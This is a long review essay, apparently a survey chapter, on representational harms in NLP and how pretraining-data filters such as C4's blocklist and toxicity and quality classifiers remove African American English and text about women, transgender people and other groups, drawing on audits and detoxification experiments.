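The argument that representational harms matter in themselves starts from how people use language to label groups and pass on beliefs about them. This is why activists have campaigned against terms such as "illegal" for immigrants. People also judge ways of speaking, and those who think a dialect is ignorant easily come to believe the same of its speakers. A system that repeats such judgments helps keep a group's social standing low, even if no one can trace a lost job to it.

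The argument requires only that representational harms damage a group's standing, and that this damage is bad even when nobody can link it to a particular decision. One could object that this still explains the harm by its effects, since low standing is bad partly because it leads people to lose jobs and housing, but the argument is compatible with representational harms having such effects.

### The case of African American English

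Blodgett and colleagues illustrate their recommendations with research on African American English (AAE). Several studies, including some of Blodgett's own, had found that programs for identifying languages and analysing grammar worked less well on text with features of AAE. Two 2019 studies, one by Davidson and colleagues and one by Sap and colleagues, had found that toxicity detectors, which score text for offensiveness, rated tweets with these features as more offensive.

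The studies of language identification and grammar only reported differences in performance. The toxicity studies also explained why a difference might matter. High toxicity scores could worsen perceptions of AAE, lead platforms to remove its speakers' tweets disproportionately, and push speakers to change how they write. Worse perceptions are a representational harm. Removing tweets limits people's opportunity to take part in public discussion, which is at least partly an allocational harm. The work of rewriting is close to what later authors count as quality-of-service harm.

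None of these papers engaged with the existing scholarship on AAE and racial hierarchies in the United States. Linguists have shown for decades that AAE follows grammatical rules, but many people still regard it as bad English and its speakers as deficient. Schools penalise them for it, they face discrimination when they look for housing, and listeners in court misunderstand or disbelieve their testimony. A toxicity detector that marks AAE as offensive adds to this prejudice, which already has serious allocational consequences, so its errors are worse than random ones would be.

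The same history affects which systems companies build. Blodgett and colleagues cite Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology*, in which an Apple employee working on speech recognition for Siri asked about African American English (AAE). The employee's boss replied that "Apple products are for the premium market". Blodgett and colleagues argue that AAE speakers tend not to be premium customers because institutions have long denied Black Americans the chance to build wealth.

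They conclude that technical fixes will be incomplete unless they also "interrogate and dismantle" the racial hierarchies behind the problem. That is a lot to ask of someone maintaining a toxicity detector, but a more modest version of the point is still useful because it affects what counts as a fix. For example, a platform could remove fewer AAE tweets by prompting users to rephrase them in standard English, but it would then be telling AAE speakers that their language was the problem.

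### What has changed since 2020

Researchers often cite the survey but seem to follow its advice on definitions less often. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems, published from 2014 onwards. It found that 155 never defined "bias" except by examples or mathematical measures, and that only three gave a definition that explicitly responded to Blodgett and colleagues.

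This is weaker evidence of neglect than it sounds. Many of the papers predate the survey, and the review gives inconsistent figures for how many of the 155 came after it. The review's standard is also so strict that a paper can state precisely what it measures and still count as having no definition. Its 82% figure therefore isn't comparable with the 16% of papers that Blodgett and colleagues found to have vague or missing motivations.

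The review also found that 151 of the 189 papers studied gender, while 57 studied race or ethnicity. Of the 151 papers on gender, 138 treated it as binary. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) reports a keyword analysis of 4,140 papers on bias and stereotypes in the ACL Anthology, in which gender accounted for 54.1% and race for 25.8%. These shares differ from the review's, presumably because the samples differ.

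Counts of papers measure what researchers pay attention to, which depends on convenience as well as importance. Some researchers, for example, said they chose gender because labelled data were available. The counts don't show that gender bias is the most common or most serious kind, or how many people a system has harmed. A harm that nobody studies may be rare or just hard to measure.

The same caution applies to comparing allocational and representational harm. The 2025 review *Measuring What Matters* counts 198 evaluation measures that signal allocational harm and 104 that signal representational harm. These counts appear to reverse the imbalance that Blodgett and colleagues found.

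However, Blodgett and colleagues counted papers about written language, whereas *Measuring What Matters* counts individual measures, 791 of them from 257 papers, and covers every kind of AI except robots and other embodied systems. Its measures include ratios of loan approvals and people's own ratings of whether a decision seemed fair. Its main search used the ACM Digital Library and IEEE Xplore, not the ACL Anthology, so it may have missed much research on language. The search covered papers from January 2017 to August 2023, before most of the work on current language models.

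The reviewers also assigned each measure to a type of harm according to how its source paper framed it, so similar comparisons of error rates could count as allocative in one paper and representational in another. Blodgett and colleagues had separated what a paper said it was about from what it measured, and the reviewers' method partly recombines them. The figures are good evidence that researchers across AI often describe their measures in terms of allocation, but not that language researchers have started to measure allocational harms.

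*FairFund-Bench* (2026) gives better evidence of a change. It lists earlier audits of allocation decisions by language models, which shows that researchers now test such decisions directly. It describes the audits' results as mixed and contradictory, even for the same models.

The review *Measuring What Matters* found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of a single component, such as a model or dataset, to a harm that users later experienced. None of the 104 representational measures examined how people interact with a system's outputs. Only about 27% of all 791 measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, so developers often had little guidance on whether a score was acceptable.

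### What practitioners use

People who evaluate commercial systems have run into similar problems. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 practitioners between June and August 2024 for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025). All 12 tested systems built on language models, including chatbots and search engines. Six worked at large technology companies, three at AI startups, two at large companies outside technology and one at a nonprofit.

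The practitioners knew of many published instruments (datasets, metrics and software for measuring harm). They mentioned StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of test sentences about stereotypes, and Llama Guard, a program that flags unsafe text. But no more than one or two of the 12 practitioners used any given instrument, and five said they had found none they could use.

The practitioners' most common complaints were about validity (whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to) and specificity (whether it suits the system under test). One practitioner rejected a dataset from Jigsaw, a Google unit, that was supposed to reveal gender bias in hate speech detectors, because many of its examples merely contained words about gender. Others stopped trusting public benchmarks after finding mislabelled examples in them. (Researchers have found similar flaws in tests built from paired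 sentences, which a later section covers.) On specificity, a practitioner whose product was for offices needed tests of workplace situations, not casual chat.

Half of the practitioners also worried about contamination. A model may score well on a public benchmark because its training data included the questions. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders often can't check. Some practitioners used published benchmarks only as inspiration for private ones, according to an earlier report on the interviews, *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024).

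Even a valid instrument could produce results that were hard to act on. One practitioner described getting a number and having to ask "when will this number become problematic?" Some gave low priority to measuring harms that they didn't know how to fix. Others had no time to search for existing instruments, or couldn't use them because of data licences or security rules. Several said that their employers gave them less incentive to measure representational harms than other kinds, such as quality-of-service harms. In some companies, colleagues thought it wasn't worth testing for openly demeaning text because models trained to behave well were so unlikely to produce it. That reasoning doesn't account for subtler harms, such as a list of famous soccer players that contains only men.

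These interviews are useful for identifying obstacles but can't show how common they are. Harvey and colleagues sent unsolicited emails to 73 practitioners, which led to only one interview, and found the other participants through personal contacts, social media and referrals. They acknowledge that people who had struggled with published instruments were probably more likely to take part. The interviewers also had a prepared list of problems and asked directly about any that a participant hadn't raised, which may have increased the number of complaints. The interviews are more than two years old, and practitioners may have adopted newer instruments since then.

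Many of the practitioners built their own tests from private data instead. This is a sensible response to contamination and poor fit, but outsiders can't inspect the tests or compare their results across companies. Published research may therefore poorly reflect how companies look for representational harm and how often they find it.

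## What audits of filtered training data found

Companies seldom disclose the text they train their models on, so researchers studying what filtering removes mostly use public corpora. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) is the best-known example, because researchers could compare it with a version that skipped one of its filters, the blocklist. The blocklist removed text labelled as African American English (AAE) at nearly seven times the rate for text labelled White-aligned. But AAE was already very scarce in C4 before the blocklist was applied, and many of the labels seem to be wrong.

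### How Google built C4

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) built C4 at Google to train the language model T5, which they introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. They started from the April 2019 text of Common Crawl, which extracts about 20 terabytes of text from web pages each month. Most of this text is gibberish, menus, error messages and duplicates, so they cleaned it with eight kinds of rule.

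| Rule | What it removed |
|---|---|
| Punctuation | Lines that didn't end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark |
| Length | Lines of fewer than three words and pages of fewer than five sentences |
| Blocklist | Pages containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words" |
| JavaScript | Lines containing the word "Javascript", which were often warnings to switch it on |
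| Placeholder text | Pages containing the phrase "lorem ipsum" |
| Code | Pages containing a curly bracket |
| Duplicates | All but one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurred more than once |
| Language | Pages to which langdetect, a program that identifies languages, gave less than a 99% probability of being English |

No rule mentions a social group, but several could affect groups unequally. People who write informally often leave out full stops, and the punctuation rule deletes the lines where they do. The language rule could remove varieties of English that langdetect handles badly.

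Researchers have examined the blocklist most closely. It was originally used to keep offensive words out of a search engine's autocompletions, which is a sensible use because never suggesting the word "sex" does little harm. Discarding every page that contains the word does much more harm, and it even affected T5's vocabulary. Raffel and colleagues derived the vocabulary from the cleaned text, so T5 represents "sex" as two tokens, "s" and "ex".

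### What the blocklist removed

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) released a version of C4 that had gone through every filter except the blocklist. Any document in that version but not in C4 must have contained a word on the blocklist.

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before the other filters | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion |
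| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

The other filters removed about 64% of the English documents. The blocklist removed about 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the remaining tokens, because the documents it removed averaged about 1,400 tokens and those it kept about 430. A longer document has more chances to contain a listed word, so the blocklist partly filters out documents for being long.

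Dodge and colleagues drew 100,000 of the removed documents at random and used an algorithm to sort them into 50 clusters with similar vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, which held 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care, so the blocklist clearly removed a lot of text that wasn't obscene. The other 69% of documents weren't all harmless, though, since some clusters corresponded to hate speech, and a cluster's description can be wrong about individual documents in it.

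They then searched for 22 patterns of words for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, such as "muslims" and "bisexual". For each pattern they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between a mention and removal, which one can write as:

PMI = log [P(removed | mention) / P(removed)]

A positive value means that the blocklist removed documents containing the mention more often than documents in general. Mentions of sexual orientation, including "heterosexual", had the highest values, above those for racial and ethnic groups.

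A high PMI doesn't show that the removals were mistakes, so the researchers also read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" (apparently 50 for each word). They judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex relationships, including marriage and dating, and the blocklist may have caught some because "same-sex" contains the word "sex". With samples this small, each percentage could be off by 12 or 13 points. Most of the sampled pages were the kind the blocklist was meant to remove, which gives it some support. Pornographic sites often use "lesbian" as a category, which probably explains part of the high PMI.

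Finally, Dodge and colleagues examined whose English the blocklist removed. They looked at dialect because it is usually impossible to find out who wrote a web page, and they thought guessing would be ethically questionable. They used a classifier that Su Lin Blodgett and two other researchers had built in 2016 from 60 million tweets with known locations and US census data on race and ethnicity. It estimates the probability that a document is in AAE, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or some other variety, and they gave each document the most probable label.

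The blocklist removed 42% of the documents labelled AAE and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned and 7.2% of the rest. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using blocklists to build a corpus from web pages. They classified the exclusion as an allocational harm, which the next section examines.

### How scarce AAE already was

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied the same classifier to 12 public corpora, including C4 with and without its blocklist. They counted 447,032 documents labelled AAE before the blocklist and 280,604 after it. The whole corpus shrank much less:

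AAE documents: (447,032 − 280,604) / 447,032 ≈ 37%

All documents: (395 million − 365 million) / 395 million ≈ 8%

The 37% is a little lower than the 42% that Dodge and colleagues reported, but both audits found that the blocklist removed a disproportionate share of these documents.

The blocklist nevertheless accounts for little of AAE's scarcity. Documents labelled AAE made up only 0.11% of C4 before the blocklist was applied and 0.07% afterwards. If it had removed them at the same rate as other documents, about 413,000 would have remained instead of 280,604, still only 0.11% of the corpus. AAE's share is similarly small in other corpora.

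| Corpus | Share of documents labelled AAE |
|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.0009% |
| RedPajama | 0.007% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | 0.01% |
| FineWeb (sample) | 0.03% |
| C4 | 0.07% |
| C4 without the blocklist | 0.11% |
| RefinedWeb | 0.12% |
| Dolma | 0.12% |
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | 0.18% |

FineWeb-Edu has the smallest share and among the strictest filters, since its makers keep only highly educational pages. RedPajama-v2, a large pool of lightly filtered text for experiments with filters, has the largest. Filtering therefore seems to matter, but even the lightly filtered pool contains very little AAE. (The document counts that Deas and colleagues give for the RedPajama-v2 sample work out at nearly 0.4%, which is still tiny.)

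The most likely explanation is that the pages Common Crawl collects contain little AAE to begin with. C4's earlier rules may also have removed some, but neither audit counted AAE in the text before those rules were applied. *Data Caricatures* suggests that another reason developers haven't corrected the shortage is that they choose training data partly by how well the resulting models do on standard benchmarks. These benchmarks draw on material such as academic exams and video captions, and are unlikely to contain AAE.

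Deas and colleagues call AAE under-represented compared with the US population. This baseline is debatable, because not all Black Americans speak AAE, and those who do may write their websites in mainstream English. Dodge and colleagues also found that nearly half the pages in a sample of C4 were hosted outside the United States. One could instead compare C4 with all English writing on the web. By that comparison, much of the shortage would come from who publishes web pages and the style they write in.

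The AAE that remains after filtering is often a poor record of how people speak. About 12% of the documents labelled AAE in C4 shared a run of eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, compared with nearly 15% before the blocklist was applied. Lyrics are part of Black culture, but few people talk to a chatbot in that style. Some of the matches may be ordinary phrases, but the researchers' collection of lyrics was incomplete, so they would have missed other lyrics.

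Three annotators, all native AAE speakers with a background in linguistics, also judged a sample of the texts. Of the C4 texts in which they saw AAE features, they thought 51% were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of these didn't seem to be written by a human, and others came from company social media accounts, one of which posted "Ball out by clicking the link below". A model trained on C4 may therefore learn AAE partly from advertisers' imitations of it.

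The annotators also judged that 24.5% of the AAE texts left in C4 reinforced stereotypes about AAE or its speakers. This figure is weak evidence, because they agreed with one another no more often than expected by chance. Deas and colleagues gave them no detailed definition of a stereotype because they wanted the annotators' own views. The same judgments suggest that the blocklist helped somewhat, since the annotators more often found texts from the version of C4 without it inappropriate or stereotyped.

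### Whether the dialect labels are right

Deas and colleagues' annotators also checked the classifier. They read 1,054 texts, most of them from C4, and looked for features of AAE. They usually agreed with one another but often disagreed with the classifier.

| Classifier's probability of AAE | Documents in C4 | Sampled texts with AAE features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
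| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 and above | 120 | 23.0% |

More than half the texts in every row had no recognisable AAE features, and the classifier was least accurate where it was most confident. Many of the false positives were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The classifier was trained on tweets, where mentioning a rapper may be a fair clue to how somebody writes, but on a web page the name may be there only to attract search engines.

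The table's rows also add up to only about 60,000 documents, roughly a fifth of the 280,604 labelled AAE in C4. A document gets the AAE label whenever AAE is the most probable of the four categories, even if its probability is just above 25%. The other four-fifths of the labelled documents thus have AAE probabilities below the range that the annotators checked. Their labels could be more accurate, if the trend in the table continues, or less accurate.

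This makes the 42% removal rate hard to interpret. Suppose that 40% of the labelled documents really contained AAE. Call their removal rate *r* and the removal rate for the mislabelled documents *q*. Then:

0.42 = 0.4*r* + 0.6*q*

The equation holds if the blocklist removed 90% of the real AAE and 10% of the mislabelled documents. It also holds if the blocklist removed 5% of the real AAE and 67% of the mislabelled documents, which could happen if the mislabelled documents were mostly lists of explicit song titles. The 42% figure is the removal rate for documents labelled AAE, and by itself it is almost no evidence of how much real AAE the blocklist removed.

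Deas and colleagues provide evidence that the blocklist disproportionately removed real AAE. Their annotators found real AAE more often in texts labelled as AAE from outside the filtered corpus than in those that survived the blocklist. This suggests that the blocklist removed real AAE at a higher rate than mislabelled text, although the sample favoured documents about which the classifier was confident.

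Deas and colleagues also ran a program that detects 17 grammatical features of AAE, such as leaving out "is" in "he running". Every feature was less common after the blocklist was applied, and leaving out "is", previously the most common, became much rarer. Speakers use these features at different rates depending on region and class, so the blocklist may have affected some speakers more than others. The program is a useful second check because it relies on grammar instead of artists' names, but they ran it on documents that the dialect classifier had selected.

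A page in AAE that contains little slang might also be mislabeled as White-aligned. If the blocklist spares such pages, the true removal rate for AAE is lower than the labels suggest. The annotators did not check the Hispanic-aligned label, so the 32% figure is even less certain. It is reasonable to conclude that the blocklist removed a larger share of AAE than of mainstream English, but not that this share was 42%.

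### Newer filters and AAE

Most developers now use trained classifiers alongside or instead of blocklists. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters, including language identifiers, a toxicity classifier, quality classifiers and language models that rate a page's quality. They took 235,490 documents from RedPajama-v2 that the dialect classifier rated at least 80% likely to be AAE, and the same number that it rated at least 80% likely to be White-aligned. To compare filters with different scales, they converted each score to the number of standard deviations above or below that filter's average.

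Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAE documents lower scores on average, which makes removal more likely. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were classifiers trained to prefer text resembling Wikipedia.

This result is weaker than it looks. Deas and colleagues chose documents with high AAE probabilities, but in C4 such documents were the least likely to actually contain AAE. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, most of the "AAE" documents may have been lists of names and search terms, which a quality filter is supposed to reject. A lower average score also doesn't show how many documents a filter would remove, because that depends on the threshold the developer sets.

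Their second experiment avoided much of the labelling problem by using text from known sources: transcripts of conversations with AAE speakers, hip-hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the filters scored the transcripts highest, and 12 scored the tweets above the lyrics. There was no matching set of transcripts from white speakers, so the experiment can't show whether the filters treat AAE speech worse than other speech. It does suggest that filters may not be the main obstacle, because most of them score natural AAE speech above lyrics, but transcripts of it are rare online. Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

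### Mentions of women and men

A filter can also affect groups by removing text about them, whoever wrote it. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, tested this with seven filters. They took five samples of about 103,000 documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 release and matched the names of people mentioned to entries in Wikidata, a public database. They then sorted the people into four groups by gender and origin. The origin label "post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and certain minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the percentage of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

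| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| fastText (toxicity) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check (toxicity) | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality classifier, Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
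| Quality classifier, OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The word lists and toxicity classifiers generally removed more mentions of women. Stranisci and Hardmeier describe this as a systematic increase in women's under-representation. That description fits C4's blocklist well but Perspective API poorly, because Perspective API removed mentions of all four groups at nearly the same rate.

The quality classifiers had the opposite effect, on a much larger scale. They compare each document with examples of good writing from either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. Women accounted for 21.5% of mentions before any filtering. Based on the table, C4's blocklist would reduce this to about 21.2%, while the OpenWebText classifier would raise it to about 24.7%. A developer who used both would probably increase women's share of mentions relative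 to the original crawl, but would have fewer mentions of everyone.

A larger share of mentions may not be an improvement, depending on what the text says. Among the Western women whose mentions the lists and toxicity classifiers removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, though it was not among the five most common occupations of Western women in the samples. For men, the occupations in the removed text were much the same as in the text as a whole. Some of the gap between women and men therefore comes from filters removing text they were meant to remove. The test also covers only people famous enough to have entries in public databases, so it doesn't measure how filtering affects mentions of ordinary people or words such as "women" and "immigrants".

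The quality classifiers were also bad at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia classifier kept 90.5% of the sentences that at least one of the other filters flagged, according to a table in the paper (its text gives 93.5%), and the OpenWebText classifier kept 69.3%. Both classifiers kept flagged sentences at a higher rate than sentences in general, of which they kept 85% and 55%, respectively.

Flagging is only a rough guide to whether text is harmful. The phrases on the Hatebase list that matched most often included "married to" and "of white". The toxicity classifiers also disagreed with one another, and profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the fastText classifier flagged. A developer's choice of filter therefore affects which kinds of harm it looks for and which people's mentions it removes.

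Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on English language models to find out which filters developers use. They identified eight approaches, including blocklists and lists of banned websites. Reports on ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, didn't mention any filtering of harmful text, and others described it only in general terms. Google's report on Gemma, for example, describes the filtering in a single paragraph, which mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". Stranisci and Hardmeier see a trend toward less disclosure, so results from C4 may be a poor guide to the training data of today's leading models.

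### Writers' countries, occupations and topics

Filters can also favour some writers over others because of where they live or what they write about. For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) gathered 10.3 million websites with a page describing their creators. They used programs to extract each creator's interests, occupation and country from this page, then ran ten quality and language filters on another page from the same site. This is better than guessing a writer's dialect, because people chose how to describe themselves. But companies and other organisations ran about three-quarters of the sites, and the researchers deliberately left out race and gender.

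One set of quality rules, which DeepMind used for its model Gopher, removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% of those from Northern Europe. Removal rates varied much more by topic and occupation. The rules removed 47% of pages in a cluster about women's fashion and 19% of those about law. They also removed 42% of pages by jewellery designers and 16% of those by counsellors.

Fashion pages scored badly on the language filters too. Lucy and colleagues read some of the low-scoring pages and found lists of product names that had probably accompanied pictures. Discarding such lists may be reasonable, but a rule about the form of a page can remove more pages from some occupations than from others, and so perhaps affect men and women unequally.

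Language filters can also remove English pages from countries where English isn't the main language, because they treat each page as being in a single language. For instance, a Taiwanese shop's page may fail a test for English if it describes products in both English and Chinese. C4's 99% threshold was especially strict. Lucy and colleagues had already restricted their data to pages that another program classified as probably English, so they would have missed some of the pages that such filters remove.

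Geographical gaps also have causes other than filtering. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51.3% of C4's pages were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. Many websites use servers abroad, so these figures may understate how much Indians and Nigerians wrote, but this is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

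*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* cites a 2022 study by Gururangan and colleagues, which found that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and OpenWebText tend to prefer text from wealthy, educated and urban areas. Stranisci and Hardmeier used the same two sources for their quality classifiers. A filter may therefore raise women's share of mentions and still favour writers from wealthier areas.

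### Recent audits and attempts at fairer filters

The most direct recent audit is *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026). They ran four pretraining filters, including C4's blocklist, on text from the same August 2024 crawl, and looked for names and for words that indicate gender or origin. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for unsafe content.

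Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, C4's blocklist flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The figures were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. The guardrails showed the same pattern, so text about transgender people and women may be filtered again after training. The Hatebase list flagged a smaller share of sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than about cisgender people (5.7%) because it contains no slurs aimed at transgender people.

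These percentages are shares of the sentences that at least one filter flagged, not of the whole corpus. For example, if the four filters together flagged 50 of 1,000 sentences about transgender people and 100 of 1,000 about cisgender people, C4's blocklist would remove about 38 sentences about transgender people and 49 about cisgender people, even though its percentage is higher for transgender people. The audit is therefore better evidence of which filter flags a group's sentences than of how much text about the group is removed.

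The blocklist flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, while Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged 8.1%. A rate as high as the blocklist's needs checking, because it could come from many near-identical pages, such as copies of one advertisement, and might not recur in another crawl.

Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences, and would have kept 88.5% of those that filters had flagged. One of these sentences, apparently from a review, praised two characters, a lesbian and a Black drag queen, using a word that can be a slur. The students' verdict isn't comparable with that of Dodge and colleagues, though it seems much harsher on filters. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guardrails disagreed, and filters are probably most likely to get those wrong. The students also saw only single sentences, and a harmless sentence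 can come from a pornographic page.

The filters also missed harmful text. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, one guardrail put 2,948 in its category for harmful representation and toxicity. Filtering can therefore remove harmless text about a group while leaving in text that demeans that group.

Other work from 2026 examines newer ways of choosing text but doesn't measure their effects on social groups. The FineWeb-Edu dataset is filtered with a classifier that scores pages for educational value. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that reformatting documents to look like Wikipedia reversed the classifier's decision on about 7% of them, letting in pages it would otherwise have rejected. Style can presumably also get good pages rejected, which would put people who don't write like encyclopedia editors at a disadvantage.

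*Hubs or Fringes* (2026) proposes selecting web pages by how central they are in the web's network of links, regardless of their content. The paper warns that this could under-represent regions and languages whose websites have fewer links between them. Mixing in pages from the edges of the network partly corrects for this, and it also made the paper's models more capable.

Few developers seem to have designed filters to avoid these disparities. Stranisci and Hardmeier single out the makers of Dolma, who tested their toxicity classifier on several dialects of English. They also describe two approaches that rely less on automatic removal. The builders of ROOTS, the corpus used to train the model BLOOM, held workshops with language researchers to choose which websites to crawl. Meta's Llama 3 team detected toxic text without removing it and used the information later in development.

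A more technical remedy comes from research on image generators. *Not Safe for All* (2026) examines filters that block unsafe requests for pictures and tests two ways of making them fairer to speakers of different dialects. The simpler way is to train the filter on equal amounts of text from each of six varieties of English, but there is rarely enough labelled text in marginalised dialects to do this. The alternative, GroupDRO, changes what the training minimises. An ordinary filter learns to make its average error small, and it can achieve this while doing badly on a rare dialect. GroupDRO minimises the error for whichever group currently has the highest:

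minimise over filters: max over groups *g* of (average error in group *g*)

The groups are the 12 combinations of six varieties and two labels, toxic and not toxic. Corpus builders could train a toxicity classifier in the same way. They would still need some examples from every dialect, and the method doesn't correct wrong labels. If the people who labelled the examples mistook harmless AAE for abuse, a filter that fitted every group well would repeat their mistake.

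Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing each filter's flag rates for different groups. This would be an easier first step and would let outsiders spot a disparity before anyone trained a model, but it wouldn't settle how much text from each group a corpus should contain. Deas and colleagues want developers to keep more representative African American English (AAE), particularly for medical and legal uses, but they warn that collecting it without its speakers' consent could threaten their privacy. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English, so a model may need to learn AAE mainly to understand it.

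## What training experiments show, and which kind of harm filtering is

Training experiments suggest that filtering out toxic text makes language models less toxic but worse at predicting African American English (AAE) and text about some minority groups. The clearest evidence on individual groups comes from two 2021 studies, which used models far smaller than today's and did not test C4's blocklist. Researchers disagree about whether excluding a group's text from a corpus is an allocational, representational or quality-of-service harm. The answer depends on who loses something, which an audit of the removed text can't show.

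### Experiments that compared dialects and groups

Most of these experiments measure a model's loss, which is the average of −log *p* that training lowers. Researchers often convert it to perplexity:

perplexity = exp(average of −log *p*(next token | preceding tokens))

A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If an intervention raises perplexity more on AAE than on other English, it has damaged the model's ability to predict AAE more than its ability to predict other English.

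In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used four methods to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2 medium, a model with about 350 million parameters. In one, they trained it further on online comments that raters had judged non-toxic. This is the closest of the four to filtering a pretraining corpus, though GPT-2 had already learned from other text. The other three methods acted only when the model generated text, for example by producing ten continuations and keeping the least toxic.

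"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" tested detoxified models on pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African American English (AAE) and one in White-aligned English. Detoxification raised perplexity on both, but more on AAE. It also raised perplexity more on tweets that mentioned minority identities than on White-aligned tweets. With one method applied at generation time, perplexity rose by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities and 2.1 on White-aligned tweets.

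The largest gap came from another generation-time method at its strongest setting, where perplexity on AAE was almost 400 times as high as on White-aligned English, up from about three times before the intervention. The higher figure is a poor guide to what a training filter does. The starting ratio may be more informative, because GPT-2 evidently had difficulty with AAE even though OpenAI didn't use C4's blocklist on its training text.

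Xu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare the detoxified models' continuations of 100 short prompts with those of the original GPT-2. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations were worse after AAE prompts than after White-aligned ones, especially at staying on topic. Training on non-toxic comments was the only method that didn't make the text less fluent, so it may do less damage than the others.

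The likely cause is the data used to train toxicity classifiers. Raters who don't know AAE mistake harmless sentences in it for abuse, and a lot of real abuse mentions minorities. A classifier can therefore learn to treat a dialect or the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity. This would affect a corpus filter as much as a filter on a chatbot's replies.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested training filters more directly in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 and on three versions of it from which they had removed documents that Perspective API scored as likely to be toxic. They then had each model continue each prompt 25 times. The table shows how often Perspective API rated at least one of the 25 continuations as toxic.

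| Removed documents scoring above | Documents kept | After toxic prompts | After non-toxic prompts | With no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra filter | 100% | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% | 11% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% | 4% |

Human raters agreed that filtering made the models less toxic, including after AAE prompts. With the strictest filter, their average toxicity rating fell from 0.11 to 0.02 after AAE prompts and from 0.10 to 0.04 after White-aligned ones. Perspective API still scored continuations of AAE prompts as more toxic than those of White-aligned prompts, which suggests that some of the gap in its scores came from its own errors.

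But the strictest filter also made the model substantially worse at predicting text. The model's loss rose to roughly that of a model a third of its size, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. The decline was hard to see in ordinary output, which raters found nearly as grammatical and comprehensible as before.

Filtering also raised the model's loss more on text by or about some groups than others. Before filtering, loss was almost the same on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412), but filtering raised it more for sentences about women. Among ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterward. Filtering also widened the gap between AAE tweets and White-aligned tweets, which had starting losses of 5.53 and 4.77, so perplexity was already about twice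 as high on AAE tweets.

Welbl and colleagues started from the ordinary version of C4, which the blocklist had already filtered, so their experiment shows the effect of adding a toxicity classifier. They also didn't train a model on a random sample of C4 the same size as the filtered data. Some of the harm to AAE could therefore come from training on less text overall, if performance drops most on rare dialects when a corpus shrinks.

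Loss can also understate a problem, as they show for filters on a model's outputs. Suppose such a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least *ε*. No text then becomes less likely than *ε* times its original probability, so for a text of *n* tokens:

increase in loss per token ≤ −(ln *ε*) / *n*

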